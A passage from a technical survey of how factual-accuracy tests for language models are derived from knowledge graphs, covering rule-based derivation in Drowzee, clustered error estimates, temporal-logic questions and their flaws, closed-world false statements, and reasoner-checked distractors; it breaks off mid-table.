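If a store lists 10,000 people who fought in one war, the rule produces 49,995,000 pairs, counting each pair once and not pairing anyone with themselves. Another 10,000 people spread evenly over 1,000 wars produce only 45,000 pairs. Both cases use the same number of stored facts about participants, but the single war yields over a thousand times as many questions.

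Hu and colleagues measured the growth on four sets of data. The totals in the table include the stored facts.

| Data | Stored facts | Total after derivation | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial university records | 133.6 million | 332.6 million | 2.5 times |
| Sample of DBpedia | 5.0 million | 97.0 million | 19 times |
| Archaeological artefacts | 18.8 million | 533.3 million | 28 times |
| Random network with a transitive relation | 0.1 million | 22.9 million | 229 times |

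They used a sample of DBpedia because the full result did not fit into their server's 512 gigabytes of memory. But the size of the result depends as much on the rules as on the data. Urbani and colleagues applied 9,396 rules from DBpedia's ontology to 112 million facts and got only 33 million results, including copies of stored facts. The job took 91 seconds on a laptop.

### What reasoning costs

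Rules like the ones in this example can be written in a language called Datalog. For a fixed set of Datalog rules, the running time is at worst polynomial in the size of the store. The transitivity rule has three variables, so n entities allow at most n³ ways to fill them in, and doubling the number of entities multiplies that limit by eight. For the 54,483 entities in Drowzee's store, the limit is still about 160 trillion combinations, although a good program checks only those for which the premises exist.

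Reasoning in OWL 2 RL, a restricted version of the ontology language OWL, also takes polynomial time because it can be done with Datalog rules. In full OWL 2, the worst-case running time can grow exponentially or faster. One reason is that its axioms can contain "or". If every citizen is a citizen either by birth or by naturalisation, a reasoner may have to consider both possibilities for each person, and 30 people give more than a billion combinations. Many real ontologies are much easier to reason over. For example, Vaidya and colleagues used a reasoner on the 9,969 classes of the Disease Ontology.

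### From 1.6 million facts to 7,200 questions

Drowzee applies a relation's assigned rule by querying Prolog for every pair of entities that satisfies the conclusion, and it saves each pair as a derived fact. The procedure that Li and colleagues published in 2024 does not apply rules again to these derived facts, so a conclusion that depends on two different rules requires a composition rule that includes both.

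Li and colleagues used SWI-Prolog, a free version of Prolog, and sampled a subset of the entities for each query instead of loading all the triples at once. They did this to prevent errors from what they call "excessive stacked strings". They do not report whether they tried loading them all, or how many facts the rules derived. For the 2025 version, they kept the sampling method and the 7,200 questions.

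Drowzee's fact store was not especially large. Hu and colleagues' program processed the 133.6 million university records in under five minutes on a server with the same amount of memory. The rules were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the bottleneck was Prolog or the way Drowzee used it.

Drowzee's 1,647,206 triples and 54,483 entities allow a rough estimate of how many facts it could have derived. If every subject and object were one of those entities, an average entity would have about 30 incoming and 30 outgoing links. If the links were also evenly spread, they would form about 50 million two-step chains. Most of these chains join relations that no sensible rule would combine, but a rule that applied to just one chain in a thousand would still derive 50,000 facts, about seven times the number of questions in the test.

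There are several reasons to keep the test small. Many derived facts make poor questions because they merely reverse a stored fact or concern categories that nobody would ask about. Others have no natural wording or no single correct answer. Running the test also costs money. The 2024 experiments took 120 hours on graphics processors, and at that rate a million questions would take nearly 17,000 hours.

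Extra questions also add little precision. GPT-4 gave acceptable responses to 75.3 per cent of the 7,200 questions. If the questions were independent, the margin of error at 95 per cent confidence would be about 1 percentage point, and ten times as many questions would reduce it only to about 0.3. But questions derived from the same store are often not independent, so the real margin may be much wider.

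### Questions that share premises

Suppose a test has 20 questions, each about whether a different person born in Kansai was born in Japan. A model may get all 20 right or all 20 wrong, depending on whether it has learned that Kansai is in Japan. Such a test measures knowledge of that one fact more than it measures 20 separate abilities.

Statisticians call such a group a cluster. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains how to allow for clusters when testing language models. The usual standard error, which measures how much a score would vary from one sample of questions to another, assumes the questions are independent. Miller's formula adds a term for every pair of questions in the same cluster. This term is positive when the model tends to get both questions right or both wrong.

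For clusters of equal size, the formula reduces to a simple correction. Let m be the number of questions in each cluster and ρ the correlation between scores in the same cluster, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the model always gets the whole cluster right or wrong. If σ² is the variance of a single score, the variance of the average over n independent questions is σ²/n. Each question also shares its cluster with m − 1 others, and each of these adds ρσ²/n² to the variance. Over n questions this comes to (m − 1)ρσ²/n, so the total is

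σ²/n × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The factor in square brackets is called the design effect. Dividing the number of questions by it gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent questions that would give the same precision.

Miller found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the usual one on DROP, a test with several questions about each passage, but only 1.10 times on RACE-H, another reading test. For MGSM, which translates each of its mathematics problems into ten languages, the ratio was 1.88. Squaring that gives a design effect of about 3.5 and, with m = 10, a ρ of about 0.28. MGSM's 2,500 questions therefore give about as much precision as 700 independent ones.

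Li and colleagues do not report a correlation for Drowzee, so the next table uses an invented test with 360 clusters, each built around a different premise, and a correlation ρ of 0.2.

| Questions per premise | Total questions | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 360 | 1.0 | 360 |
| 5 | 1,800 | 1.8 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 7,200 | 4.8 | 1,500 |
| 1,000 | 360,000 | 200.8 | 1,793 |

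With 20 questions per premise, a test of 7,200 questions is only as precise as one with 1,500 independent questions. The margin of error for a score of 75 per cent is 2.2 points, compared with 1.0 if all 7,200 were independent. Unless the tester adds new premises, the effective sample size cannot exceed 360/0.2 = 1,800, however many questions each premise has.

The difference can determine whether a test can distinguish two models. Using plausible but invented figures, Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference 80% of the time takes about 969 independent questions. The 7,200 questions would be enough if ρ is 0.2, but not if it is 0.5, which reduces their effective size to 686. This assumes that the differences between the two models' scores are as correlated as the scores themselves.

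The clusters of derived questions overlap, unlike those in reading tests, which usually don't. The question of whether Emi was born in Japan shares Facts 2 and 3 with the same question about Jun, and it shares Fact 1 with the question of whether Emi was born in Kansai. Miller's formula puts each question into only one cluster. A tester could merge all overlapping clusters, but in a densely linked store this may leave one enormous cluster and no way to calculate an error. It is easier to choose questions that share no premises, at least among the premises that a model might plausibly not know.

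*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using standard errors based on the central limit theorem, such as Miller's, for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. If a model answers all of 20 questions correctly, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as though the score were certain. A test with thousands of questions may have a similar problem if they all depend on a few dozen premises. *evalci* (2026) presents a Python library that makes calculations like Miller's easier to run. The paper attributes Miller's threefold ratio to repeated answers to the same question, but the ratio came from different questions about the same passage.

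### Choosing which questions to keep

If we shorten a long list of derived facts by drawing from it at random, giving every fact the same chance, the test questions will be mostly about hubs. In the example of the wars, about 999 of every 1,000 questions would concern the one large war.

Drawing equal numbers of questions for each rule makes it possible to compare rules. When Li and colleagues generated questions with each type of rule separately in 2024, transitivity produced the most hallucinations. That does not prove that transitivity is hardest for models, because the rules apply to different relations and some of the expected answers may be wrong. Sampling by rule also does not limit the influence of hubs, since one war can still supply nearly all the questions for a rule.

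Sampling by relation stops a common relation such as "located in" from crowding out the rest. But it also gives a relation with 50 derived facts as much weight as one with 50 million, so a mistake in a rare relation can noticeably change the overall score.

Sampling by depth, the number of stored facts behind a conclusion, can show whether models do worse on longer inferences. It is better to count stored facts than rounds of forward chaining, because each round of transitivity can double the length of the chains covered. Ten rounds are enough for the chain of 1,000 places, although the longest inference uses 999 stored facts. If a fact has several derivations, it makes sense to count the shortest, since a model could use that one.

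Sampling by entity limits how many questions involve the same person, place or event, which reduces the influence of hubs. Limiting the number of questions per premise does more for precision. In the invented case above, cutting that number from 20 to 5 removes three quarters of the test but keeps two thirds of the effective sample size. A tester can combine this limit with equal numbers of questions for each rule and depth, as long as the store has enough different premises.

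All these schemes change what the overall score means. If a test has equal numbers of easy and hard relations, its average score does not estimate how a model would do on all derivable facts. The tester can report a separate score for each group or weight the groups by size, but weighting by size restores the hubs' influence on the result.

To set a limit on questions per premise, the tester also needs to estimate ρ, which can't be done from a test with only one question per premise. Miller recommends drawing whole clusters when estimating variance from a subsample. A tester could therefore estimate ρ by running a small pilot with every question from a few dozen premises, and use the estimate to decide how many questions per premise are worth keeping.

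## Facts that hold only for a time

Immanuel Kant was born in 1724 in Königsberg, which is now Kaliningrad, Russia. The composition rule that put Emi Hanazuka's birth in Japan would therefore wrongly put Kant's in Russia. Königsberg was Prussian when he was born, and the Soviet Union took it over only in 1945. The error arises because the two premises are true at different times, and a plain triple doesn't include a date.

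Facts about offices cause the same trouble. Take this rule:

`served_under(X, Z) :- holds(X, us_secretary_of_state), holds(Z, us_president)`

The rule that the US secretary of state serves under the president holds at any one moment. Colin Powell was secretary of state from 2001 to 2005, and Barack Obama was president from 2009 to 2017. Without the dates, the rule implies that Powell served under Obama, and likewise that every secretary of state served under every president.

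### Validity intervals

Wikidata's editors can date a statement with qualifiers, extra fields such as "start time" and "end time". The two dates give the statement's validity interval, the period in which it was true. *Machine Knowledge* (2020), a survey of how people build and maintain fact stores, gives the example of Germany's capital, which was Bonn from 1949 to 1990. A question about the capital in 1986 has to be based on the Bonn statement.

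The tester repairs a rule by making it intersect the time intervals in which its premises hold. The conclusion then holds from the later start date to the earlier end date. If the later start date comes after the earlier end date, the rule produces no conclusion.

`served_under(X, Z, S, E) :- holds(X, us_secretary_of_state, S1, E1), holds(Z, us_president, S2, E2), S is max(S1, S2), E is min(E1, E2), S =< E`

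In Prolog, `is` does the arithmetic and `=<` means "at most". For Powell and Obama, the later start is 2009 and the earlier end is 2005, so the rule derives nothing. For Powell and George W. Bush, who was president from 2001 to 2009, it gives 2001 to 2005. A birth happens at a single moment, so for Kant the program only has to check whether the city was in Russia in 1724.

Whole years can be too coarse to show whether two terms overlapped. Condoleezza Rice was secretary of state from 2005 to 2009, so her term and Obama's share that year, and the rule still produces the false conclusion that she served under him. Exact dates alone don't fix this, because she left office on the day he took it, 20 January 2009. The program also has to treat each interval as ending just before its end date.

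Database designers call this kind of combination a temporal join. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs*, used it to build a test called TDBench. One of its questions is who was president of the host country during the 1988 Summer Olympics. The program joins a table of Olympic Games to a table of leaders where the country matches and the dates overlap. To ensure a single correct answer, it relies on the database owner's declaration that a country has at most one president at a time.

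The repair works only if the facts have dates. *Evaluating List Construction and Temporal Understanding capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) criticises TempLAMA, an earlier test built from Wikidata, for including answers without start dates. A missing end date is ambiguous, since the fact may still be true or nobody may have recorded when it stopped.

### The operators of metric temporal logic

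The 2025 version of Drowzee also generates questions about timing itself. It uses metric temporal logic, a formal language for statements about when things happen, with numerical limits such as "within 40 years". Li and colleagues count time in whole years. A formula φ is true or false at a particular year t, given a history H of recorded events and their intervals. The notation (H, t) ⊨ φ means that φ is true at t given H. A formula that consists of a single event is true at t if one of the event's recorded intervals contains t.

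Four operators look ahead from t. The numbers a and b set how many years ahead the window begins and ends.

| Operator | True at year t if | Years t for an event lasting from s to e |
|---|---|---|
| Finally [a, b] | the event is under way in at least one year from t + a to t + b | s − b to e − a |
| Globally [a, b] | the event is under way in every year from t + a to t + b | s − a to e − b |
| Next | the event is under way in year t + 1 | s − 1 to e − 1 |
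| Until [a, b] | a second event is under way in some year t + d, with d from a to b, and the first event is under way in every year between t and t + d | needs several rules |

The Prolog program computes the last column. For "finally", the window has to overlap the event, so it must begin no later than e (t + a ≤ e) and end no earlier than s (t + b ≥ s). Together these give s − b ≤ t ≤ e − a. For "globally", the whole window has to lie inside the event, so t + a ≥ s and t + b ≤ e.

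One of the paper's examples is the cartoon series *Ben 10*, which aired from 2005 to 2008. The formula is that it airs at some point 1 to 3 years from now. Slightly shortened, the Prolog rule is:

`finally_1_3(S, E) :- ben_10(S1, E1), S is S1 - 3, E is E1 - 1, S =< E`

This gives 2002 to 2007. For 2002, the window is 2003 to 2005, which ends in the first year of the series, and for 2007 it starts in the last year. For 2000, the window is 2001 to 2003, so the expected answer is "no". Claude 3.5 answered "yes". It gave the correct broadcast dates but placed them between 2001 and 2003.

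The example for "globally" is the Victorian era, from 1837 to 1901, with a window of 30 to 50 years ahead. The formula is true from 1807 (1837 − 30) to 1851 (1901 − 50). It is false in 1800, because the window then runs from 1830 to 1850 and its first seven years come before Victoria's reign.

For "until", Li and colleagues combine the life of Charles Dickens (1812 to 1870) with the Victorian era, looking 10 to 20 years ahead. The program first takes the years of the era up to one year after Dickens's death, 1837 to 1871. It then moves this range back by 10 to 20 years and keeps only the years in which he was alive, which gives 1817 to 1861. But the paper's question template uses the wording that the first event continued until the second "started". The Victorian era had started 24 years before 1861, so for that year a model could reasonably answer "no" when the expected answer is "yes".

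### Testing the theorem

Li and colleagues state a theorem that their translation into Prolog is sound and complete for any formula and any history. This means that the rules return only years in which the formula is true (soundness) and all such years (completeness). Both properties are relative to the recorded intervals, so if the store has the wrong dates for *Ben 10*, the expected answers can be wrong without contradicting the theorem.

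Even relative to the recorded intervals, the published rules do not always meet this standard. Suppose a mayor serves two adjacent terms, recorded as 2001 to 2004 and 2005 to 2008, and the question is whether, starting from 2002, she is in office throughout years 0 to 5 (2002 to 2007). By the definition, the answer is "yes", because each of those years belongs to one of her terms. But the "globally" rule shifts each recorded interval separately, giving 2001 to 1999 for the first term and 2005 to 2003 for the second. Both are empty, so the expected answer is "no" and the rule is incomplete. Merging adjacent terms before applying the rule would fix this. The "finally" rule doesn't have the problem, because a single year in either term is enough.

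The "until" rule can also be unsound. Grover Cleveland was US president from 1885 to 1889 and from 1893 to 1897, with Benjamin Harrison in between, and William McKinley was president from 1897 to 1901. The formula that Cleveland is president until McKinley is, 1 to 10 years ahead, is false in 1887 because of Harrison's term. But the rule looks up Cleveland's intervals twice and doesn't require both lookups to use the same one. It can use the second term to reach McKinley and the first to confirm that Cleveland was president in 1887, so it wrongly returns 1887 to 1889 as a period when the formula holds.

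A smaller mismatch affects events with only one interval. The rule requires the first event to be under way in year t itself, but the definition of "until" doesn't. With a window of 10 to 40 years, the Dickens formula is true in 1811 by the definition, but the first year the rule returns is 1812.

Drowzee's method of assigning dates is probably a bigger problem than any of these. Its rules give a triple the start and end dates of either its subject or its object. That is reasonable for a television series and its original broadcaster, but not for a marriage. Dickens married Catherine Hogarth in 1836, but the rules would date the marriage from 1812 to 1870, his lifespan, or from 1815 to 1879, hers. Either way, the expected answer to whether they were married in 1820 would wrongly be "yes". Using the start date on the marriage statement itself would avoid this.

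### Results on models from 2023 and 2024

Li and colleagues gave 1,800 temporal questions to nine models, including GPT-4, GPT-4o and several versions of Llama and Mistral. They classed between 16.7 and 39.2 per cent of the responses as hallucinations, depending on the model. If the questions were independent, the margin of error would be about 2 percentage points. Every model did better than on Drowzee's non-temporal questions, but the two sets of questions differ in too many ways to show that reasoning about time is easier. The models are several generations old, so their rates don't predict those of current models.

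"Finally", "globally" and "until" produced the most hallucinations, and "not" produced the fewest. GPT-4's hallucination rate for "next" was 20 per cent. If the 1,800 questions were divided evenly among these five operators plus "and" and "or", each operator had about 257. A rate of 20 per cent would then have a margin of error of about 5 points, so small differences between operators mean little.

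Some of the larger differences may come from the test itself, since the rules for "globally" and "until" can produce wrong expected answers. But Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different method. They tested eight models, also from 2023 and 2024, on 13 relations between time intervals. The models did poorly when a term of office had to contain a given period, which is the same condition as "globally". Kim and colleagues gave the models the relevant database rows, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the errors.

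Kim and colleagues also checked the dates that models gave in their explanations. On questions about the current state of affairs, drawn from Wikipedia data, the models answered 56.9 per cent correctly on average, but only 35.2 per cent of responses had both the right answer and the right dates.

### Questions that go out of date

The answer to a question about the present can become outdated after a test is released. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined five older tests and found that by July 2025 between 24 and 64 per cent of the time-sensitive questions had outdated answers. One test from 2023 still listed China as the most populous country, although India had overtaken it. Models were marked wrong for giving the current answer on between 8 and 24 per cent of these questions, depending on the test and the model. The figures are approximate, because the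 automated search for current answers was right only about 90 per cent of the time.

Many derived questions can go out of date at once, because they share premises. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34, abolished all 696 districts and replaced 10,035 communes and wards with 3,321. If a tester had derived questions from the old map by transitivity, the answers about which country a ward is in would still be right, but the answers about its province would be wrong for wards in the 29 provinces that the reform merged into provinces with different names.

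In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) built a test of 7,995 questions about this reform, with answers from official tables. Where an answer changed, they usually store the old one as well, so they can tell outdated answers from other mistakes. They also include places the reform did not change, for comparison. In their questions, "now" means 1 July 2025. By September 2026, three provinces had become centrally run cities, and four questions were out of date. Phan and Nguyen leave released versions unchanged and plan to build new ones from later official sources.

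The results are a good argument for putting a date in the question, since an undated question partly measures which date the model defaults to. Of the 67 models tested, at least 20 contained information about the reform. Yet when asked which province an old address was in, with no date given, 14 of those 20 gave only the new province in at most 11 per cent of cases. Adding a month and year raised this to as much as 100 per cent.

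Including a date in a question also prevents its answer from changing. *StaleBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents retrieve outdated facts from memory, uses 892 Wikidata facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, and computes from their qualifiers which value was current in each year. But the date must affect the answer. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) generated 16,011 questions from dated facts in *ChronoQG* and accepted a time condition only if it ruled out some possible answers.

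Testers who want to ask about the present can use a dated copy of the store, as *TIME* (2025) does with Wikidata from 1 November 2024, or regenerate the answers whenever the store changes. Kim and colleagues designed TDBench so that updating the database updates the questions. According to the survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), AntiLeakBench uses only triples that appeared in Wikidata after a model's training data ends, which is meant to stop models from answering from memory.

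A new triple is not necessarily a new fact. *MQuAKE* (2023) compared copies of Wikidata from April 2021 and April 2023 and found that most differences came from editors reclassifying things, such as changing the *Encyclopédie* from an encyclopedia to a written work. To find real changes, such as a new British prime minister, the researchers had to choose six relations by hand.

Regeneration also fails if editors haven't updated the source facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) audited questions drawn from Wikidata and found that Wikidata's own answers were out of date for about 75 per cent of those about headquarters. Wikidata still placed the streaming company Roku in Los Gatos, although Roku had moved to San Jose in 2019. If nobody records an end date after such a move, a program will treat the old location as current. A tester can reduce this risk by asking only about periods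 with both a start and an end date, but that rules out questions about facts that are still true.

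## False statements and wrong answer options

Most of the questions derived so far have the expected answer "yes". A model that always answers "yes" would get full marks on a test made up only of these, so a test also needs false statements. Multiple-choice tests need even more, because a question with four options needs one true statement and three false ones.

Horn rules can't prove that a statement is false, because their conclusions are always positive. A program can use them to derive that Kyoto is in Japan, but not that Kyoto isn't in Peru. To treat "Kyoto is in Peru" as false, a tester must either assume that the set of facts is complete or add an axiom that rules the statement out.

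### Ways to get a falsehood

The closed-world assumption treats every statement missing from the store as false, so it provides an almost unlimited supply of false statements. Drowzee's 54,483 entities make about 3 billion ordered pairs for each relation, and its stored triples cover hardly any of them. Most of the remaining statements really are false, but implausible ones such as "Honolulu is married to Arizona" are no use in a test. Plausible statements are more useful, but they are also more likely to be true. In the Hanazuka store, Emi's only recorded parent is Jun. Suppose the store also has an entry for Mika Hanazuka but no record of her children. The program can then generate "Is Emi a child of Mika?" with the expected answer "no", even if Mika is Emi's mother.

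Gaps in fact stores are common. *Revisiting Inferential Benchmarks for Knowledge Graph Completion* (Liu, Cuenca Grau and colleagues, 2023) cites a finding that over 93 per cent of the people in Freebase, a large fact store that has since closed, had no recorded place of birth. Under the closed-world assumption, any statement about where one of these people was born would count as false.

The 2025 version of Drowzee relies on this assumption. Its negation rule derives "was not" wherever "was" is absent. In Prolog, where `\+` means "cannot be derived", the rule for a relation r is:

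`not_r(S, O) :- \+ r(S, O)`

This is no longer a Horn clause, because one of its conditions is negated. Standard Prolog also derives nothing from the rule if r has any facts and the program doesn't supply values for S and O first. For questions about time, Li and colleagues apply the same assumption to dates, treating an event as not happening in any year from 1 to 2024 that lies outside its recorded intervals.

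Their 2024 rule was more careful because it concluded only that the denial of a recorded fact is false, which is sound. But in their example, Li and colleagues start from the false claim that Haruki Murakami won the 2016 Nobel Prize in Literature and conclude that it is false that he didn't win. Bob Dylan won that year, and the same paper uses the claim about Murakami as its first example of a hallucination.

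A reasoner can prove some statements false when the relation is functional, which in OWL means that each subject has at most one value for it. If "born in" is functional and Emi was born in Kyoto, then she wasn't born in Osaka, even if many other facts are missing. But the proof also requires the premise that Kyoto and Osaka are different places. OWL doesn't assume that different names refer to different things, so a reasoner that finds two values for a functional relation infers that they are the same thing, unless there is an axiom that they are different. A tester who doesn't check this can mark a true statement false. For example, if a store has separate entries for Mark Twain and Samuel Clemens and lists Twain as the only author of *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, the expected answer to whether Clemens wrote it will be "no", although they were the same man.

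A second problem with "born in" is that it can have several correct values for one person. The composition rule from the Hanazuka example derives that Emi was born in Kyoto, in Kansai and in Japan. A tester who treats the relation as single-valued will expect "no" when asking whether she was born in Kansai. "City of birth" is safer because it fixes the level of detail.

Disjoint classes can also be used to prove that a statement is false. If an ontology declares that no city is a federal state and lists Hamburg as a city, a reasoner can prove that Hamburg is not a federal state. The proof is valid, but the axiom is wrong because Hamburg is also one of Germany's 16 federal states. A consistency check will reveal the error only if the ontology also lists Hamburg as a state.

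The most common method is to swap one entity in a true statement for another. Choosing an entity of the same type keeps the result plausible. A program might change "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics" to "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry" and check that the store doesn't contain the new triple. But Curie won both prizes, so if the store lists only the first, the program labels a true statement false. Swapping only selects a plausible statement from those that the closed-world assumption already counts as false, without proving it false. The new statement is provably false if the relation is single-valued, the two entities are known to be different, and the stored fact is right. For example, if Emi's city of birth is Kyoto, it can't be Osaka.

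### Falsehoods that expose a wrong rule

A false statement is most informative if a model with a particular misunderstanding would accept it. Liu and colleagues design such statements for programs that predict missing facts in a store. They give the following rule as an example:

`mother_of(X, Y) :- parent_of(X, Y), gave_birth_to(X, Y)`

A program might instead learn the simpler rule that every parent is a mother. Random swaps are unlikely to reveal this because they mostly produce pairs of unrelated people, which both rules reject, so the test has to include fathers.

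Liu and colleagues compare three alternatives to random swaps. *Relevance-based sampling* combines the relation in a rule's conclusion with entities from the rule's premises. *Position-aware corruption* replaces an entity in a conclusion only with one that already occurs in the same position with the same relation, such as another person who is somebody's mother. *Query-guided sampling* removes one or more of the rule's conditions, applies the shortened rule, and uses the conclusions that the full rule would not produce as false statements. For example, removing the condition about giving birth produces statements that wrongly identify fathers as mothers.

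They tested eight systems on each kind of falsehood. The scores below are the chance that a system rates a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The scores are averages for rules in which two relations between the same pair of entities imply a third, as in the rule about mothers.

| Source of the falsehoods | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random swaps | 96.0% |
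| Relevance-based sampling | 91.7% |
| Position-aware corruption | 89.3% |
| Query-guided sampling | 85.6% |

The true statements were the same throughout, so the false statements caused the ten-point drop. A tester who reports a score without explaining where the false statements came from leaves out much of what determines the score.

Some systems learned rules that were too broad. On rules that each combine four facts, AnyBURL, which mines rules much as AMIE does, accepted 99.9 per cent of the true statements. Its precision was 57.9 per cent, which implies that it also accepted nearly three quarters of the false ones.

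Liu and colleagues can decide what counts as false because their rules don't have to describe the real world. Some rules are deliberately arbitrary, such as one that infers where something is located from what it speaks. To limit the size of the tests, they keep only a sample of each rule's conclusions, at most 200 per rule for the data from Freebase. Their published definition allows statements outside the retained facts to be used as false ones, so a conclusion that follows from the full rule but was left out of the sample can be labelled false.

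The danger is greater with real facts. If a store records that a woman is a child's parent but not that she gave birth to the child, query-guided sampling may produce "she is the child's mother" as a false statement, even though it is true. The idea still works where the relations themselves rule out this mistake. President Lincoln's paternal grandfather was Captain Abraham Lincoln, so the question "Was Captain Abraham Lincoln the president's maternal grandfather?" would test whether a model notices which parent connects them. The answer is "no" unless the same man was the father of both of the president's parents.

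### Opposites and negations

A tester can also get a "no" question by reversing the meaning of a "yes" question. Drowzee does this with synonyms and antonyms, and switches the expected answer whenever the meaning is reversed. Switching the answer works in both directions only if exactly one of the two statements must be true, and many pairs of opposites don't meet this condition.

The 2025 paper gives an example with Crohn's disease, which affects the gut, and Huntington's disease, which affects the brain. Li and colleagues first ask whether the two could share similar symptoms and signs, and expect "yes". They then ask whether the diseases "have different symptoms and signs", and expect "no". But two diseases can share some symptoms and differ in others. Both of these can cause weight loss, while diarrhoea is typical of Crohn's and involuntary movements are typical of Huntington's. A model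 that answers "yes" to both questions is right, and Drowzee's expected answer to the second is wrong.

In the 2024 paper, the same question is whether the diseases have "totally different" symptoms and signs. The word "totally" fixes the problem, since two diseases have totally different symptoms only if they share none. The general template in the 2025 paper still contains "totally", so the fault may be confined to the example. But Li and colleagues also have a language model rephrase the questions, which could easily remove the word.

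Logicians distinguish three kinds of opposites, which differ in whether both statements can be true and whether both can be false.

| Kind of pair | Example | Both true? | Both false? | "Yes" becomes "no" | "No" becomes "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictories | share a symptom / share no symptom | no | no | sound | sound |
| Contraries | is older than / is younger than | no | yes | sound | unsound |
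| Subcontraries | share a symptom / differ in a symptom | yes | no | unsound | sound |

The third row assumes that both diseases have symptoms. In the second row, neither person is older or younger than the other if both were born at the same moment.

Drowzee's template for passive verbs contains a pair of contraries. It turns the question of whether somebody was killed by a certain person into the claim that this is "impossible". If the killing happened, the claim is false and "no" is the right answer. But the claim may also be false if the killing didn't happen, because something can be possible without ever happening.

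Even the answer to a contradictory is correct only if the answer to the original question is correct. If a fact store lists no symptom that two diseases share, a program using the closed-world assumption will mark "yes" as the correct answer when asked whether their symptoms are totally different. That answer is wrong if both diseases cause fatigue and the store is missing the entry for one of them.

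### Wrong options that resemble the right one

The wrong options in a multiple-choice question, called distractors, largely determine its difficulty. If three of the four options are absurd, a student can find the answer without knowing the subject. Researchers generated exam questions from ontologies well before anyone tested language models this way, and they tried to control the difficulty by varying how similar the distractors were to the correct answer.

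One way to measure the similarity of two classes is to divide the number of broader classes they share by the number that contain at least one of them. In a simplified hierarchy, viral pneumonia belongs to six broader classes: pneumonia, lung disease, respiratory disease, viral infection, infectious disease and disease. Bacterial pneumonia belongs to the same classes, except that bacterial infection replaces viral infection. The two share five of seven classes, so their similarity is 5/7, or about 0.71. Migraine belongs only to headache disorder, nervous system disease and disease, so it shares one of eight classes with viral pneumonia, a similarity of 0.125. Bacterial pneumonia should therefore be a harder distractor than migraine.

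In small trials with students, such measures often predicted difficulty correctly, but they could fail when a question's wording gave away the answer. In *A Comparative Study of Methods for a Priori Prediction of MCQ Difficulty*, Kurdi, Leo and colleagues compare two ontology-based measures. They wanted such a measure because experts' estimates are expensive, and nobody knew how well those estimates predict actual difficulty.

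The classes most similar to the correct answer may also be correct. In *OntoURL*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2025) present a large test built from 40 ontologies, with distractors drawn from ancestors (broader classes), siblings and children. One chain in the paper lists testa as a subclass of seed coat, seed coat as a subclass of seed, and seed as a subclass of plant embryo. If a question asks which class includes testa and the expected answer is "seed coat", "seed" is a bad distractor because transitivity makes it correct too. A botanist would also object to the chain itself, because a seed coat is part of a seed, not a kind of seed.

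Vaidya and colleagues say OntoURL has 57,303 multiple-choice questions and point out that no reasoner checked that the distractors were wrong. The 2025 paper reports 58,981 questions of all types, about 50,500 of them multiple-choice. Zhang and colleagues did have experts review samples, and the experts judged more than 95 per cent of the questions correct in grammar and meaning. An error rate of 5 per cent would still leave almost 3,000 faulty questions.

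### Checking distractors with a reasoner

To close this gap, Vaidya and colleagues take a class definition from an ontology, alter it to make distractors, and have a reasoner called HermiT classify each altered version. Each definition is an axiom of the form "every A is a C", where A is a named class and C is a description. They leave out descriptions that are just a single class name, since those would be too easy, and add descriptions that a class inherits from broader classes.

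Their main example comes from PMDco, an ontology for materials science. A grain boundary is the surface where two crystals in a material meet at an angle. The axiom, as they put it into words, is that every grain boundary has exactly two members, each of them a crystal with some angle of misalignment. (The published formula has "member of" where the wording has "has member", which reverses the relation.)

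Eight operators produce the altered descriptions.

| Operator | What it changes |
|---|---|
| F1 | Replaces a class with a sibling or a descendant of a sibling |
| F2 | Replaces a class with one of its ancestors |
| F3 | Replaces a class with a direct subclass |
| F4 | Replaces a class with a disjoint one |
| S1 | Raises or lowers a number by one |
| Q1 | Replaces "exactly n" with "some" |
| Q2 | Replaces "at least n" with "some" |
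| Q3 | Replaces "some" with "exactly one" |

In the grain boundary example, S1 changes "exactly two" crystals to "exactly one" or "exactly three". Q1 changes "exactly two" to "some", which in logic means at least one. F3 replaces "crystal" with "alloy crystal".

HermiT then runs up to four checks on each altered description V: whether the ontology entails that every A is a V, whether it entails that nothing can be both an A and a V, whether it entails that every C is a V, and whether it entails that every V is a C. The descriptions fall into six categories based on the results.

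| Category | Is "every A is a V" entailed? | How V relates to A or C | Used as a distractor? | Grain-boundary example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | no | nothing can be both A and V | yes | exactly one such crystal |
| Non-entailed | no | something could be both A and V | yes | exactly two such alloy crystals |
| Weakening | yes | V is broader than C | yes | at least one such crystal |
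| Incomparable | yes | neither V nor C includes the other | yes | part of a polycrystal |
| Strengthening | yes | V is narrower than C | no | the definition plus "part of a polycrystal" |
| Equivalent | yes | V and C mean the same | no | the definition in other terms |

The two examples with a polycrystal, a solid made of many crystals, are hypothetical. They rely on the assumption that the ontology also entails that every grain boundary is part of a polycrystal.

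A definition needs at least three usable distractors to become a question. If there are more, the program picks contradictions first, then weakenings, non-entailed descriptions and incomparable ones. Within a category, it picks those whose wording is closest to the correct answer. It measures closeness by comparing numerical representations of the sentences, with a maximum score of 1. For the grain boundary, it chose a changed number (0.909), the weakening to "some" (0.856) and an alloy crystal (0.976). The alloy crystal comes last despite its higher score because its category ranks lower. Under these rules, both distractors with a changed number should have ranked above the weakening, but the published question uses only one.

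GPT-4.1 polishes the wording of the options and writes an introductory question, and GPT-5.4 rates the result. Questions that average at least 3 out of 5 go into the test. The procedure produced 112 questions from Pizza (a small teaching ontology), 2,491 from PMDco and 15,216 from the Disease Ontology.

### How many distractors are false?

Vaidya and colleagues describe every distractor as "HermiT-verified incorrect". Their own figures for the four categories tell a different story.

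| Category | What HermiT shows | Pizza | PMDco | Disease Ontology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
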